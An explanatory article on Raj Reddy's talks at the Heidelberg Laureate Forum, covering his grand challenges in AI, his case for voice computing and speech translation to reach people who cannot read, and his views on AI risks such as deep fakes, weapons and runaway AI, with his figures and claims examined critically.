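# Raj Reddy's talks and panels at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum

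## Who is Raj Reddy, and what has he presented at Heidelberg?

Raj Reddy is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and one of the founders of the field of artificial intelligence (AI). Born in 1937 in a village in Andhra Pradesh, India, he studied engineering in Madras and Sydney, then took a job with IBM in Australia. There he read a paper by John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", and decided to work on the subject. He became McCarthy's doctoral student at Stanford University in 1963, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Pioneer With Provocative Plans for Humanity*, an interview he gave at the 2024 forum. He finished in 1966, taught at Stanford for three years as an assistant professor, and moved in 1969 to Carnegie Mellon, where he has stayed. He was the first director of its Robotics Institute, from 1979 to 1991, and then dean of its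 School of Computer Science until 1999.

His early work was on getting computers to recognise speech. Kluge (2013) describes the method in *Hello, Computer!*, a press release for the first Heidelberg forum. Reddy recorded speech on tape, cut the sound wave into short segments that each corresponded to a vowel or a consonant, and had a program search a database for the best match to each segment. Once he had given the program a vocabulary, it could work out which words the speaker had said. In 1968 he controlled a robot arm by voice, and six years later he presented Hearsay, an early speech recognition system that could adapt to speakers with different pronunciations. (He taught at Stanford for three years and has been at Carnegie Mellon for more than fifty, though the press release mistakenly calls him a longstanding professor at Stanford.) In 1994 he won the Turing Award, the highest prize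 in computer science, for building "large scale artificial intelligence systems" and so demonstrating that AI had practical and commercial importance. The citation, which appears in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's profile *Raj Reddy*, does not mention speech.

The Turing Award qualifies him for the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a week-long annual event in Germany where winners of the top prizes in mathematics and computer science meet about 200 young researchers. The Forum's *Structure of the Forum* and its yearly programmes show that sessions differ in how much a speaker can say and whether others respond. In a lecture, one laureate speaks alone, in recent years usually for 45 minutes. A Spark Talk lasts 15 to 20 minutes. A Lightning talk has a single slide, and in 2024 nine laureates shared 45 minutes for theirs. The Hot Topic, added in 2014, is a panel on one subject of public interest, with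 outside experts as well as laureates. Master classes are smaller lectures for the young researchers alone.

### Nine appearances, 2013 to 2024

| Date | Session | Title or subject |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2013 | Opening lecture | Who invented the Computer: Babbage, Atanasoff, Zuse, Turing or von Neumann? |
| 20 September 2016 | Hot Topic on AI, with a presentation of his own | Voice Computing and Reaching the 3B People at the Bottom of the Pyramid |
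| 22 September 2016 | Lecture | Too Much Information and Too Little Time |
| 27 September 2019 | Lecture | Grand Challenges in AI: Unfinished Agenda |
| September 2020 | Online lecture | An AI Solution to Covid-19 Lockdown Problem |
| 20 September 2022 | Hot Topic | Deep Learning – Applications and Implications |
| 26 September 2023 | Spark Talk | Speech to Speech Machine Translation |
| 23 September 2024 | Lightning talk | Eliminating Covid Lockdowns |
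| 26 September 2024 | Spark Talk | The Promise and Perils of AI |

One row of the table is based on an inference. The Robotics Institute's list of Reddy's talks includes the one on voice computing at Heidelberg on 20 September 2016, and the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Hot Topic Session 4th HLF* includes an untitled presentation by him in that year's panel. They are probably the same talk.

He seems to have stopped coming after 2024. He is not among the 28 laureates whom the Heidelberg Laureate Forum listed for 2025, or in that year's programme. The organisers' advance list of 20 laureates for September 2026 does not include him either. Their press preview, *The 13th Heidelberg Laureate Forum begins September 13* (2026), gives the number as 21, but the extra one is evidently Shayan Oveis Gharan, a new prizewinner whom it announced as a lecturer.

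The forum filmed most of Reddy's sessions and put the recordings online. There is less written material. Slides are available for 2019, but the forum's website has only abstracts for the 2013 and 2016 lectures, and the 2023 and 2024 programmes give only the titles of his talks. The other sources are press releases, an attendee's blog post about 2013, an interview by Quanta, and an interview that Tom Geller filmed for the forum in 2019.

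In his first talk, *Who invented the Computer*, Reddy promised to examine the ideas and people without whom the modern computer would not exist. Randles (2013) described the talk from the audience in *Fantastic retrospectives*. (Amanda Randles was then a young researcher with a new doctorate; in 2025 she was on the list of laureates.) Reddy drew up a table of pioneers from Pascal to Turing, with the year of each invention and a column for each property that might make a machine a computer: whether it was programmable, electronic or binary, whether it stored its program, whether a prototype existed, and whether it came into wide use. Turing had two rows, and only his 1945 design scored a yes in every column.

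Reddy concluded that Babbage, Atanasoff, Zuse, von Neumann and Turing all deserved credit, rather than declaring Turing the winner, and stressed how isolated they had been and how little they had to work with. That was wise because, as Randles pointed out, the result depends on which columns are included. Someone suggested adding the date of the first working prototype, which would separate people who built a machine from people who only designed one. Fred Brooks, another laureate, then added details about the work of his doctoral adviser, Howard Aiken, and fellow laureate Michael Rabin passed on what von Neumann's colleagues at Princeton had told him about Turing's strong influence on von Neumann.

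### The 2019 lecture: prizes, chess and cars

Six years later, Reddy assessed AI itself against criteria in the same way. In *Grand Challenges of AI*, Reddy (2019) defined a grand challenge as a hard, goal-directed research effort with "distinct metrics". He had presented a list of such problems in 1988, as president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and in the lecture he reported what had become of them and what remained.

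Reddy also argued for prizes. A funder who gives a grant has to choose a promising team and method beforehand, whereas a prize goes to whoever achieves the goal. The sponsor can therefore set an ambitious goal without knowing which approach will work, and an idea that looks too risky for a grant still has a chance. People outside the usual circle of experts can enter; Reddy's example was the Wright brothers. Prizes are also cheap for the sponsor, who pays only for success, while the competing teams together often spend more than the prize money.

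Reddy concluded from several past competitions that a prize with a time limit brings faster progress. In 1714 the British government offered rewards for a practical way of finding a ship's longitude, and John Harrison, who built the marine chronometer, had received £23,065 by 1773. In 1927 Charles Lindbergh won a $25,000 prize, offered in 1919, for a non-stop flight between New York and Paris. That prize inspired the $10 million Ansari XPRIZE for private spaceflight, which a team won in 2004, eight years after it was announced. In 2009 DARPA, the US military's research agency, hid ten red weather balloons around the United States, and a team led from MIT located all of them in under seven hours.

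His examples do not fully support his conclusion. Every prize on his slides was won, so the examples do not show how often prizes fail or how fast the work would have gone without them. Harrison's prize money took 59 years to arrive. And if the teams together spend more than the prize is worth, the sponsor gets a bargain at the losing teams' expense.

Reddy counted three challenges as met. The first was a chess machine that could beat the world champion. His slides trace the programs that led there, from Richard Greenblatt's MacHack at MIT in 1968 to Deep Thought, a machine of grandmaster strength from Reddy's own university. Several of the people behind Deep Thought went on to develop Deep Blue at IBM. Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov in 1996 but lost the match, then beat him in a match in 1997. *Grand Challenges in AI*, Reddy's abstract for the lecture, mistakenly dates the victory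 to 1996 and calls the loser "Boris Kasparov". One slide also gives 1996, while two others give 1997.

In 2019, Reddy moved on from chess to discuss Go (2015), poker (2017) and a next target, mahjong. He chose mahjong because of how much is hidden from its players. In a game with hidden cards or tiles, an "information set" is a group of situations that look identical to the player whose turn it is. Two-player no-limit poker has more of these sets than mahjong, about 10^162 against 10^121. But an average set contains about a thousand situations in poker and about 10^48 in mahjong, so a mahjong player knows far less about the state of the game.

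The second challenge was what Reddy called the "accident avoiding car". He considered it settled in 2005, when five vehicles completed a DARPA race, among them Stanley, from Sebastian Thrun's team at Stanford, and Sandstorm, from Red Whittaker's at Carnegie Mellon. (Another slide wrongly dates Stanley's $2 million win to 2007.) This verdict is generous, because the race tested whether a car could drive itself a long way over difficult terrain. DARPA tested driving in traffic, with merging, passing, parking and intersections, in a separate 2007 contest, which Whittaker's team won with a car called Boss. If a grand challenge needs a distinct metric, the 2005 race settled long-distance driving but not accident avoidance.

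### How a machine passed a school science exam

The third challenge was to show an understanding of science textbooks by taking an exam. In 2016 AI systems still failed New York State's eighth-grade science test, which is for pupils of about 13. By 2019 Peter Clark, Oren Etzioni and their team at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle had a system that answered over 90% of the questions correctly. The test used 119 multiple-choice questions from five years of exams, in their original wording, and left out any question that needed a diagram. Reddy divided this progress into three stages, each of which kept the earlier methods and added new ones.

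Retrieval alone scored 58.1%, or about 69 questions. In an example on one of his slides, the pupil has to say whether infections may come from mutations, microorganisms, toxic substances or climate changes. Three programs can look for the answer without any understanding of infection. The simplest searches a large collection of text for a sentence that contains both the question and one of the answers, and finds "Products contaminated with microorganisms may cause infection." A second uses pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. For words x and y, it is the logarithm of p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)), where p(x, y) is the probability of finding both together and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of finding each. "Infection" and "microorganisms" occur together in many sentences, so that answer scores high. A third program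 looks for a link between question and answer through a bank of 5,000 scientific terms.

They fail when no sentence states the answer. The second stage added programs that combine facts, which raised the score to 72.2%, or about 86 questions. One retrieves tuples, which are facts reduced to a few parts (such as "microorganisms, cause, infection"), and uses them to build a graph of the support for each option. Another, Multee, finds relevant sentences and estimates how far each one entails a given answer, meaning that the answer must be true if the sentence is. A third handles questions about how an increase or decrease in one quantity affects another by finding and applying a rule, such as that more friction means less speed.

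The last stage added large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language, and the score rose to 90.7%, or about 108 questions. Reddy attributed the gain to the models' use of context to resolve ambiguity. His example was a sentence that uses "bank" in three senses: relying on someone, a financial firm and the side of a river. A program that counts words treats these senses as much alike, whereas a language model uses the surrounding words to distinguish them.

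The language models added 18.5 percentage points, more than the 14.1 that all the specially built reasoning programs had added before them. The final system still included those older programs, so the gain does not measure what the language models could do alone. The system passed a clear test, but passing a multiple-choice test without diagrams does not show that a machine understands a textbook. The result is also an awkward example for a lecture in favour of prizes, because a research institute's own team achieved it over three years, not the winner of a contest.

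### The unfinished list in December 2026

Reddy's agenda for the rest of the century exists in two versions. The abstract lists eight items, starting with "Discovery of a Major Mathematical Result by AI". The slides omit that item and add two kinds of personal AI agent, the cognition amplifier and the guardian angel. Both versions include translation between any two of the top 100 languages, in text and in speech, with less than 5% error. The text and speech goals are the only items with numbers. The others have no criterion for success, which is odd because Reddy defined a grand challenge by its metrics in the same lecture, and it makes some of them hard to judge.

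AI has achieved the mathematical result on Reddy's list. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, according to "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Although Alpöge guided the work, it fits Reddy's request for a discovery "by AI", since Reddy credited Deep Blue with beating Kasparov even though Deep Blue had a whole team behind it. Reddy's abstract had said that every item on the list would need "significant breakthroughs",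 and this one took seven years.

Sanjeev Arora, another laureate, had already raised the subject at the forum in a 2025 Spark Talk called "Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?". The organisers also planned a panel on AI in mathematical research for September 2026, two months before the proof.

Summarising media was to cover books, talks, music and movies. People now routinely use language models to summarise books and talks, so those can reasonably come off the list even without an official test. Movies are harder because much of a film is not in its dialogue. It is not obvious what a summary of a symphony would be, and Reddy's slides don't explain it.

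"Encyclopedia on demand" also comes without an explanation. If it means an article on any subject, written when a reader asks for it, language models provide that. If the article must also be as trustworthy as one in a good encyclopedia, the goal seems only half met, because the models' articles still sometimes contain made-up facts, worded as confidently as the true ones. The same is largely true of Reddy's wish to get the right information to the right people at the right time and in the right language, except that the language requirement also depends on the translation goals.

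Remote repair in space and self-reproducing robots, the remaining two, should both count as open. They require machines that handle physical objects, so a model that can prove theorems is only part of what is needed. The lack of metrics also affects them most. Reddy did not say whether a human operator on the ground may help with the repairs, or whether the satellite must have been designed for servicing. Self-reproducing robots are even less clearly defined, since the term could cover both a robot that assembles a copy of itself from finished motors and chips and one that starts from ore.

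## What does he want AI to do for people who cannot read?

The two translation goals on the 2019 list are part of a project that Reddy has promoted at Heidelberg since 2016. He wants computers that people can use entirely by speaking and listening, so that someone who cannot read can follow a book, buy things online or talk to a stranger abroad. He calls this voice computing. In the title of his presentation to the 2016 panel on AI, he said it could reach three billion people, all at the "bottom of the pyramid", his phrase for the world's poorest.

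Reddy said in 2022 that everyone can speak, so a machine that listens and answers removes the need to read. (Many deaf people cannot speak, and they would need something else.) "No typing, no touching, no nothing," he said in 2016, in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Could Amazon Echo improve life in a rural Indian village?* Siri and the Amazon Echo already worked roughly this way, but their makers had built them for what he called "commercially-viable languages", such as English and Mandarin. Reddy thought this was backwards, because people who can read a major language can type and hardly need a voice assistant, whereas a speaker of isiXhosa or Uyghur might find speech the simplest way to use a computer.

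Reddy said "the technology exists" and cited a translation system that Microsoft demonstrated in 2012, when its head of research, Rick Rashid, spoke in English and the audience heard Chinese. That was optimistic, since Rashid himself said that speech recognition still got about 15% of words wrong, according to Opus Research's *Microsoft's Head of Research Showcases Speech to Speech Translation* (2012). English and Chinese also have far more recordings and text to learn from than isiXhosa.

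Reddy blamed the companies' "wrong business model", since the poor are customers too. Almost a billion people lived on less than $2 a day, so together they had less than $2 billion a day, much of which went on food. The forum's blog post overstated the market when it concluded that the world's poorest could spend billions of dollars a day. They also speak many languages, and a company has to pay for data and testing again for each one it adds, so a small language may not be worth serving even if the total market is large. India has instead set up a public programme for speech-to-speech translation, Mission Bhashini. According to Rediff (2025), Indian universities already knew how to build prototypes, though many people doubted that the country could catch up with the multinationals.

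Reddy calls the neglected languages orphans. In the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Three big ideas to change the world with Raj Reddy*, another conversation from 2016, he uses the word for people whose language has no written form. In 2024 he told Nauka govori, a Bosnian science site, that "orphan languages" are those with few speakers. But the number of speakers only partly explains the neglect. Maltais, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *NaijaS2ST* that Nigerian Pidgin is poorly represented in the data that developers use, even though it has over 121 million speakers and is among the 20 most spoken languages in the world.

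The other two of his "three big ideas" in 2016 were online commerce, which would lower prices in remote villages, and "digital democracy". The blogger took "digital democracy" to mean voting over the internet but found him "not very specific". That guess was probably right, because Carnegie Mellon University lists a talk on internet voting that he gave to India's Election Commission seven weeks earlier. If people voted by voice, others might overhear them, and voters who cannot read would have no written record to check.

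### Three billion, two billion or 739 million?

At the 2022 panel Reddy spoke of about two billion people. The official figure is much lower. In 2024, 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy, two-thirds of them women, according to *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, from the UN's department for social affairs (UN DESA). The UN's development agency (UNDP) still used that figure in September 2026, in *The words that change lives*. Reddy's two billion is 2.7 times that figure, and his other number, three billion, is four times it.

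The figures differ in large part because he was counting different groups. The three billion are people with low incomes. In *AI*, his slides for a talk in Chennai, Reddy (2018) described them as living on less than $2.50 or $3 a day (the same slide gives both) and assumed that most were "semi-literate". The two billion included people who can read but "cannot understand", according to panel moderator Katherine Gorman's account in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Hot Topic*. *Deep Learning is Human, Through and Through*, in Communications of the ACM, omitted those words when quoting him, which makes his figure look like a plain mistake.

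The official figure comes from UNESCO. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026) explains that UNESCO counts people as literate if they can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life, even if they could not follow written health instructions or fill in a job application. The number of people who would struggle with a screen full of text must therefore be well above 739 million. That does not establish Reddy's figure of two billion, and neither account of the panel reports him giving a source for it.

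In 2024 he added a different aim, telling Nauka govori that technology "should help illiterate people to become literate". Voice computing, by contrast, lets them manage without reading. The two aims could conflict, because someone whose phone reads everything aloud has less reason to learn. His 2019 slides included one attempt at teaching, the $15 million Global Learning XPRIZE, for tools that children could use to teach themselves basic reading, writing and arithmetic within 15 months. Two teams, Kitkit School and Onebillion, won it that year.

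### How a machine translates speech

Reddy's 2023 Spark Talk was about speech-to-speech translation, which turns speech in one language into speech in another without the user having to read or type. The traditional method is a chain of three programs, which *CVSS-X* (2026), a paper on a collection of translated speech, traces back to 1991. A recogniser writes down what the speaker said, a translator turns that text into text in the other language, and a synthesiser reads the result aloud. Developers can train each program separately, on whatever data they have for it. But mistakes pass down the chain, which *MCAT* (2025) describes as error propagation. If the recogniser writes "fifty" when the speaker said "fifteen", the translator has only the wrong number to work from, and the synthesiser reads the mistranslation aloud.

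The alternative is a single model that translates speech directly into speech. An early one, Translatotron, worked on spectrograms, which record how strong a sound is at each pitch from moment to moment. Later models learn a limited set of short speech units from recordings, predict the translation as a sequence of those units, and turn the sequence into audio.

A single model of this kind can work without text, whereas the chain needs a written form of the language for its recogniser to produce. The single model can therefore serve the spoken-only languages that Reddy mentioned in 2016. But it normally learns from recordings of the same sentences in both languages, and small languages have very few of those.

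Single models have not replaced the chain even where data is plentiful. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) reports that in the latest rounds of IWSLT, a regular evaluation of speech translation systems, chains again did better than direct models across several language pairs.

### The 2019 target in numbers

Reddy's 1988 list of challenges included a "translating telephone". AI100's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?*, part of a long-running Stanford study of AI, lists it among the challenges that researchers have fully or largely solved. The 2019 version is much harder because it must handle 100 languages with no more than 5% error.

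Each of 100 languages can be translated into 99 others, which makes 9,900 directions. No one has good data for most of them, such as Telugu to Zulu. Developers can avoid this problem by translating everything through English, which needs only 198 directions (99 into English and 99 out of it) but adds a step that can introduce errors.

Suppose recognition and translation are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The result is then right 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so the error is almost twice the 5% Reddy allowed. Adding a second translation step, through English, lowers the share that is right to about 86%. To keep the total error to 5%, each stage's error would have to be about 2.5% in a two-stage system and about 1.7% in a three-stage one. These figures assume that the synthesiser makes no mistakes. In practice, errors are not independent. A good translator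 may use the context to correct "fifty" to "fifteen", while a single misheard verb can ruin an otherwise correct sentence.

Reddy also did not define "error". In speech recognition it usually means wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. At a 5% error rate, with errors spread evenly, a ten-word sentence would be entirely right only about 60% of the time. Translation has no equivalent count, because a sentence can have many good translations. Researchers instead score how closely the output resembles a human translation, but that score does not convert into a percentage of mistakes. "Top 100" is also unclear, because Nigerian Pidgin belongs on the list if languages are ranked by number of speakers, but perhaps not if they are ranked by commercial value.

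Speech recognition alone still has an error rate above 5% on one broad test. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) presents a system from Meta that recognises more than 1,600 languages. On a test covering 102 of them, its best version got an average of 6.1% of characters wrong. The share of wrong words would normally be higher, since one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. On another set of recordings, in 1,143 languages, the error was 1.9%, so the result depends heavily on the material. Progress has been fast. On 81 languages that both systems cover, OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 had an error of 22.6% and Meta's system 5.6%.

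### Any book, any film, anyone, by 2032

At the 2022 panel, Reddy predicted that in ten years "even an illiterate person can read any book", watch any movie and talk with anyone in the world in their native language. He introduced this as a slogan, but it can be tested in 2032. He added that after almost 60 years in the field he had not expected such technology to become practical in his lifetime.

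Much of this has already happened for speakers of major languages. In June 2026 Google released Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, which detects more than 70 languages and translates speech continuously while keeping the speaker's tone and pace, according to *Google翻訳アプリで70言語のリアルタイム音声翻訳が可能に、新モデル「Gemini 3.5 Live Translate」登場* (2026), from the Japanese news site ケータイ Watch. In October Google (2026) extended live speech translation in Meet, its video-call service, to 63 languages. Steele (2026) reported in *Google Meet expands real-time translation across 63 languages* that the new version was at first available only to some eligible users.

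Even if each of the 70 languages can be translated into every other, that makes 4,830 directions, just under half of Reddy's 9,900. Still, companies have gone far beyond English and Mandarin, and one released an open recogniser for 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no earlier system had covered. Reddy's complaint that companies build only for profitable languages fits their finished products better than their research.

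Results for less favoured languages are much weaker. Maltais and colleagues recorded 284 people reading sentences from the news in English, Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and tested several systems on the recordings. They scored translations from the four Nigerian languages into English text out of 100, based on overlap with a human translation. A chain that used Google's Gemma 4 as its translator averaged 31. SeamlessM4T, a single model, averaged 27, and 39 after further training on the new recordings. Language models that take in sound directly did better than either when the researchers gave them a few examples, but they were only about as good as the chain when the output was speech.

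The researchers could not test SeamlessM4T's speech output from English into the Nigerian languages, because it produces speech only in languages with plenty of data. This direction matters most to Reddy's illiterate user, who wants to hear an English book or film in Hausa. The volunteers could also read, and many came from universities. A system that does well on their careful reading may do worse with a farmer who never went to school and is speaking in a noisy market.

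Some parts of the forecast are harder than others. A book is already text, so a machine only has to translate it and read it aloud. A film also needs speech recognition, often with music and several voices in the background, and a conversation needs everything to work quickly in both directions. By 2032 all three will probably be routine in the languages that most people speak. Taken literally, though, the forecast covers all of the roughly 7,000 native languages, and it will probably fail on that reading. Recognition is only the first stage, and Meta's recogniser handles less than a quarter of those languages. Waibel (2025), a pioneer of speech translation and a colleague of Reddy's at Carnegie Mellon, said that systems had reached human level on popular tests but that the dream of a world free of language barriers "has not yet been reached".

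### The replies from Machuve and Mohamed

Dina Machuve, a data scientist who also spoke, avoids the language problem by working with images, which she called "the universal data format". Africa has about 2,000 languages and, in many places, low literacy. Her tools detect diseases in poultry and crops from pictures, so one model can serve farmers whatever language they speak. According to Communications of the ACM, she added that no AI technologies exist for the 2,000 languages. That was too sweeping, since Google Translate already handled several, including Hausa and Swahili.

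Machuve's approach works well for a narrow task. A photograph can show what is wrong with a chicken, but the farmer still has to learn what to do about it, and a picture doesn't help with a novel or a phone call. She also named languages as "an important area" for AI in Africa, so she was not dismissing speech (Mihai, 2022, *A Hot, Hot Topic Hits the Stage at #HLF22*).

Shakir Mohamed, a researcher at DeepMind, asked who was doing the work. He and others had counted the papers by people in Africa at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, between 2006 and 2016, and found none. The number for Latin America was also zero, or perhaps one. Reddy had spoken mainly about what companies should build for the poor, but Mohamed wanted people from the neglected regions to build more of it themselves. Graham Neubig, another Carnegie Mellon researcher, made the same complaint in Science's *AI often mangles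 African languages* (2024): "It's not the people who speak the languages making the technology."

This has begun to change. Science describes Masakhane, a volunteer network led mainly by African researchers, and HausaNLP, which Shamsuddeen Hassan Muhammad co-founded partly because Siri could not speak Hausa. Muhammad also worked on the Nigerian recordings, along with others from Masakhane and a Nigerian Pidgin Wikipedia group. But the lead researchers work in Canada, and one team member is at Google DeepMind.

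### Do people who read little use voice tools?

Reddy's plan also depends on people wanting to use a computer by voice. Sangeet Swara, a telephone forum where callers share songs, poems and jokes, is an encouraging case. Its designer built it for people held back by low literacy, language, poverty or poor connections, according to the University of Maryland's *Social Computing for Social Good in Low-Resource Environments*. It works on a $10 mobile phone. In six weeks it received 25,000 calls, with 5,400 posts from 500 people and 140,000 ratings from 1,500 people, according to course slides from the University of Washington. Callers moderated the forum themselves, and when they sorted 50 posts into categories, they agreed with experts on 98% of them.

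Those numbers do not show how many callers were unable to read. Blind people also used the service, including one who said blindness had kept him from getting an education, so demand for voice tools extends beyond the group Reddy usually talks about. The callers were listening to one another, in a language they already shared. Sangeet Swara is therefore good evidence that people will use a cheap phone to hear other people, but much weaker evidence that they will want to talk to a machine.

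## Does he think AI is dangerous?

Reddy worries about lost jobs, faked videos and AI weapons, but he does not expect AI to enslave or exterminate anyone. He sees it as a tool for extending people's abilities. At the 2024 forum he told Quanta Magazine that, as a graduate student, he had tried to publish a definition of his field. He argued that engineering enhances people's physical capabilities, while computer science and AI enhance their mental ones. The definition was promptly rejected, but he still thinks he was right.

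On this view, AI helps people think as a crane helps them lift. But people decide what a crane lifts, whereas Reddy has long wanted software that works out for itself what its user needs.

### Cognition amplifiers and guardian angels

In *Too Much Information and Too Little Time*, the abstract for his second talk of 2016, Reddy wrote that people make mistakes, forget things, lose patience and look for the easiest way out. Because computer chips improve exponentially and people do not, people have more and more information to deal with in the same number of hours. He proposed two kinds of personal AI agent to help. A cognition amplifier, or "Cog", anticipates what its user wants to do and helps do it with less effort. A guardian angel, or "Gat", looks for dangers its user has not foreseen, possibly catastrophic ones, and gives a warning. Both would always be on and learning, without getting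 in the way.

A user could die if a guardian angel misses a danger, whereas a cognition amplifier's wrong guess wastes only a few minutes. But making the guardian angel more sensitive would also produce more false alarms. Suppose a serious danger comes up once in ten years, and the guardian angel checks every day and raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe days. The user then gets about 36 false alarms for every real danger, and may well have stopped listening by the time the real one comes. The false alarms would also worsen the "scarcity of attention" that Reddy meant these agents to help with.

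Joseph Sifakis, another Turing Award winner, compared a system's trustworthiness with the criticality of its task in his 2019 forum lecture, *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems?*, according to SciLogs' *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems and Seeing the Classics* (2019). Trustworthiness here means the system's ability to behave as expected despite mishaps, and criticality means how much an error would harm the task. By that standard, a guardian angel has to be far more reliable than a cognition amplifier.

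Sifakis returned to the subject in a 2023 Spark Talk, "Safe AI – A Systems Engineering Perspective". At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, he explained why the reliability of AI is hard to prove. He co-invented model checking, in which engineers write a mathematical model of a system and a program checks whether the system can ever break a given rule. Wu (2025) quotes him as saying that this method does not work for AI, because nobody can extract such a model from a neural network.

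An agent that is always on also has to watch its user all the time. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, warned at the 2022 panel that machine learning "incentivizes surveillance, intrusive data collection". She added that society "doesn't stay still" as AI systems reshape it. Mihai records no reply from Reddy, who was on the same panel. Elsewhere, the Deccan Herald reports, Reddy named surveillance and the loss of privacy among the risks of AI.

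By 2019 Reddy wanted more from both agents. He wanted cognition amplifiers to help people do a day's work in an hour, and guardian angels to let people do things they cannot do now. On his slide he described the second goal as "Leading to Super Human AI", without making clear whether the machine or its user would be superhuman. His timing is also unclear. In his Chennai slides, Reddy (2018) put cognition amplifiers two to three years away, but a year later he listed them among the challenges for the whole century.

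### A month's work in a day

Reddy was clearer in the abstract of his 2024 Spark Talk, *The Promise and Perils of AI*, where he wrote that "some of us" will have superhuman capabilities, such as getting a month's work done in a day, a speed-up of about 20 times. In the Quanta interview at the same forum, he again spoke of doing a day's work in an hour, a speed-up of about eight times.

He expected these gains to raise the world's annual output from about $100 trillion to over $1,000 trillion by 2040. That would take growth of about 15% a year, compared with the normal 3%. Faster thinking alone cannot easily produce that much growth. If half of work became 20 times faster and the other half stayed the same, total output would not double. For output to grow tenfold, about 95% of work would have to become 20 times faster, including farming, building and nursing. Reddy also expected discoveries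 in every field, and new products could make up some of the difference, but 16 years is very little time to develop them and expand their production.

A speed-up of 20 times is hard to reach even in a single job if someone has to check the AI's work. Correcting a draft is often faster than writing one, but if the checking takes a tenth as long as the work used to, the job can go at most ten times faster, and a month's work still takes at least two days.

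### The perils he named

Besides runaway AI, the 2024 abstract lists a "Jobless-future", deep fakes (realistic but false videos, pictures or recordings) and "killer weapons". Reddy described the first two as natural consequences of technological progress and said "existing societal mechanisms" could reduce or eliminate them.

At the 2024 forum, Reddy called deep fakes and disinformation "the bane of our society" and suggested using AI tools to find them, as Griffin (2024) reported in *Grand Challenges from the 11th Heidelberg Laureate Forum*. The audience at the next forum seems to have shared his concern. In a live poll, it chose "deepfakes and misinformation" as the most important AI challenge of the next ten years, according to Mihai in *Shaping AI for the People*.

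But Reddy gave a good reason to doubt that existing mechanisms are enough. He told Nauka govori that a false story in an election can be retracted, but "the damage is already done". Existing mechanisms such as corrections and libel suits come after publication. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had been much less confident at the 2022 panel. He worried about harm to democracy and personal security, from military uses to "Big Brother", and doubted that political institutions, or society as a whole, could deal with it. He admitted that he had no answer either.

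Reddy bases his confidence on history. "Technology has always caused problems," he told Quanta, giving the example of cars, which people drove without a licence, killing others, until governments stepped in. Rules often do develop this way, but the deaths come first, so the example is reassuring only about dangers that leave a society able to learn from them.

Reddy wanted "humane intelligent weapons" that would target precisely, spare bystanders, schools and hospitals, and disable the enemy rather than destroy it. In a Hong Kong lecture also titled *The Promise and Perils of AI*, he called for a treaty on autonomous weapons like the one on chemical weapons. The Heidelberg abstract does not mention a treaty.

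At the 2016 panel, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had said of such weapons, "I see no way we can guarantee compliance with the laws of war," according to CIO Australia. A precise weapon hits what it is aimed at, but the laws of war also require someone to choose the right target, which can mean telling a soldier from a civilian or noticing that a fighter is trying to surrender. Reddy's weapons might well save lives if a person makes that choice, but Sharkey's objection still applies if the machine makes it.

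Reddy dismissed the fear of runaway AI as "media hysteria". He compared it to worrying about an asteroid hitting the Earth, and thought the fear might lead people to throw out "the AI Baby with the bath water". The comparison is poor because the chance of an impact is much the same from one year to the next, while companies are working hard to make AI more capable. Governments also take asteroids seriously without giving up space travel. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into one to see whether it could change the asteroid's path.

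A year earlier, Martin Hellman, a laureate who helped invent public-key cryptography, had treated the danger as an open question. ZME Science (2019) reported from an earlier forum that he has worked since the 1980s to raise awareness of the risk of nuclear war. In his 2023 Spark Talk, "Existential Threats of AI", he asked how seriously AI threatens civilisation, how that risk compares with others, and what would have to change between countries to reduce it. His abstract, in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Exhibition Tour and Press/Alumni Get-Together*, which contains the 2023 programme, doesn't answer these questions. Reddy had spoken at the same forum two days before, but about translating speech.

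### Homo connecticus and the chimpanzees

Reddy gave his fullest argument against the fear of extinction at a press conference during the 2016 forum. As CIO Australia reported it, it goes roughly like this:

1. A new kind of human, "Homo connecticus", will emerge. It will probably look like today's humans and may owe its new abilities to AI and other tools rather than to its genes.
2. It will not compete with other people for the same resources, as Homo sapiens did with the Neanderthals.
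3. A more capable species can leave a less capable one alive. Humans could kill all the chimpanzees and monkeys, but they don't.
4. Homo connecticus will therefore leave other people alone, and the two will coexist peacefully.

He did not expect this within 100 years, but thought it might happen within 1,000. He said people should be prepared, but that "we shouldn't worry about it at this point".

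At that year's panel, someone asked whether machines would one day surpass humans in intelligence. Reddy replied, "When the next evolution happens, we won't be on top, I guarantee it." This sounds much darker, but it fits what he said at the press conference if "we" means people as they are now. Homo connecticus would then be on top, and everyone else would survive below it. His reply fits less well if he meant that machines would be on top, since his argument for peace was about a new kind of human.

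Thomas Dreier, a legal scholar on the panel, suggested that "some of us may stay on top while others do not", which is close to what Reddy described. In Reddy's analogy, the people without the tools are the chimpanzees. They would probably be the poor, whom Reddy has spent years trying to reach with voice computing, though he is not recorded as connecting that work to the analogy.

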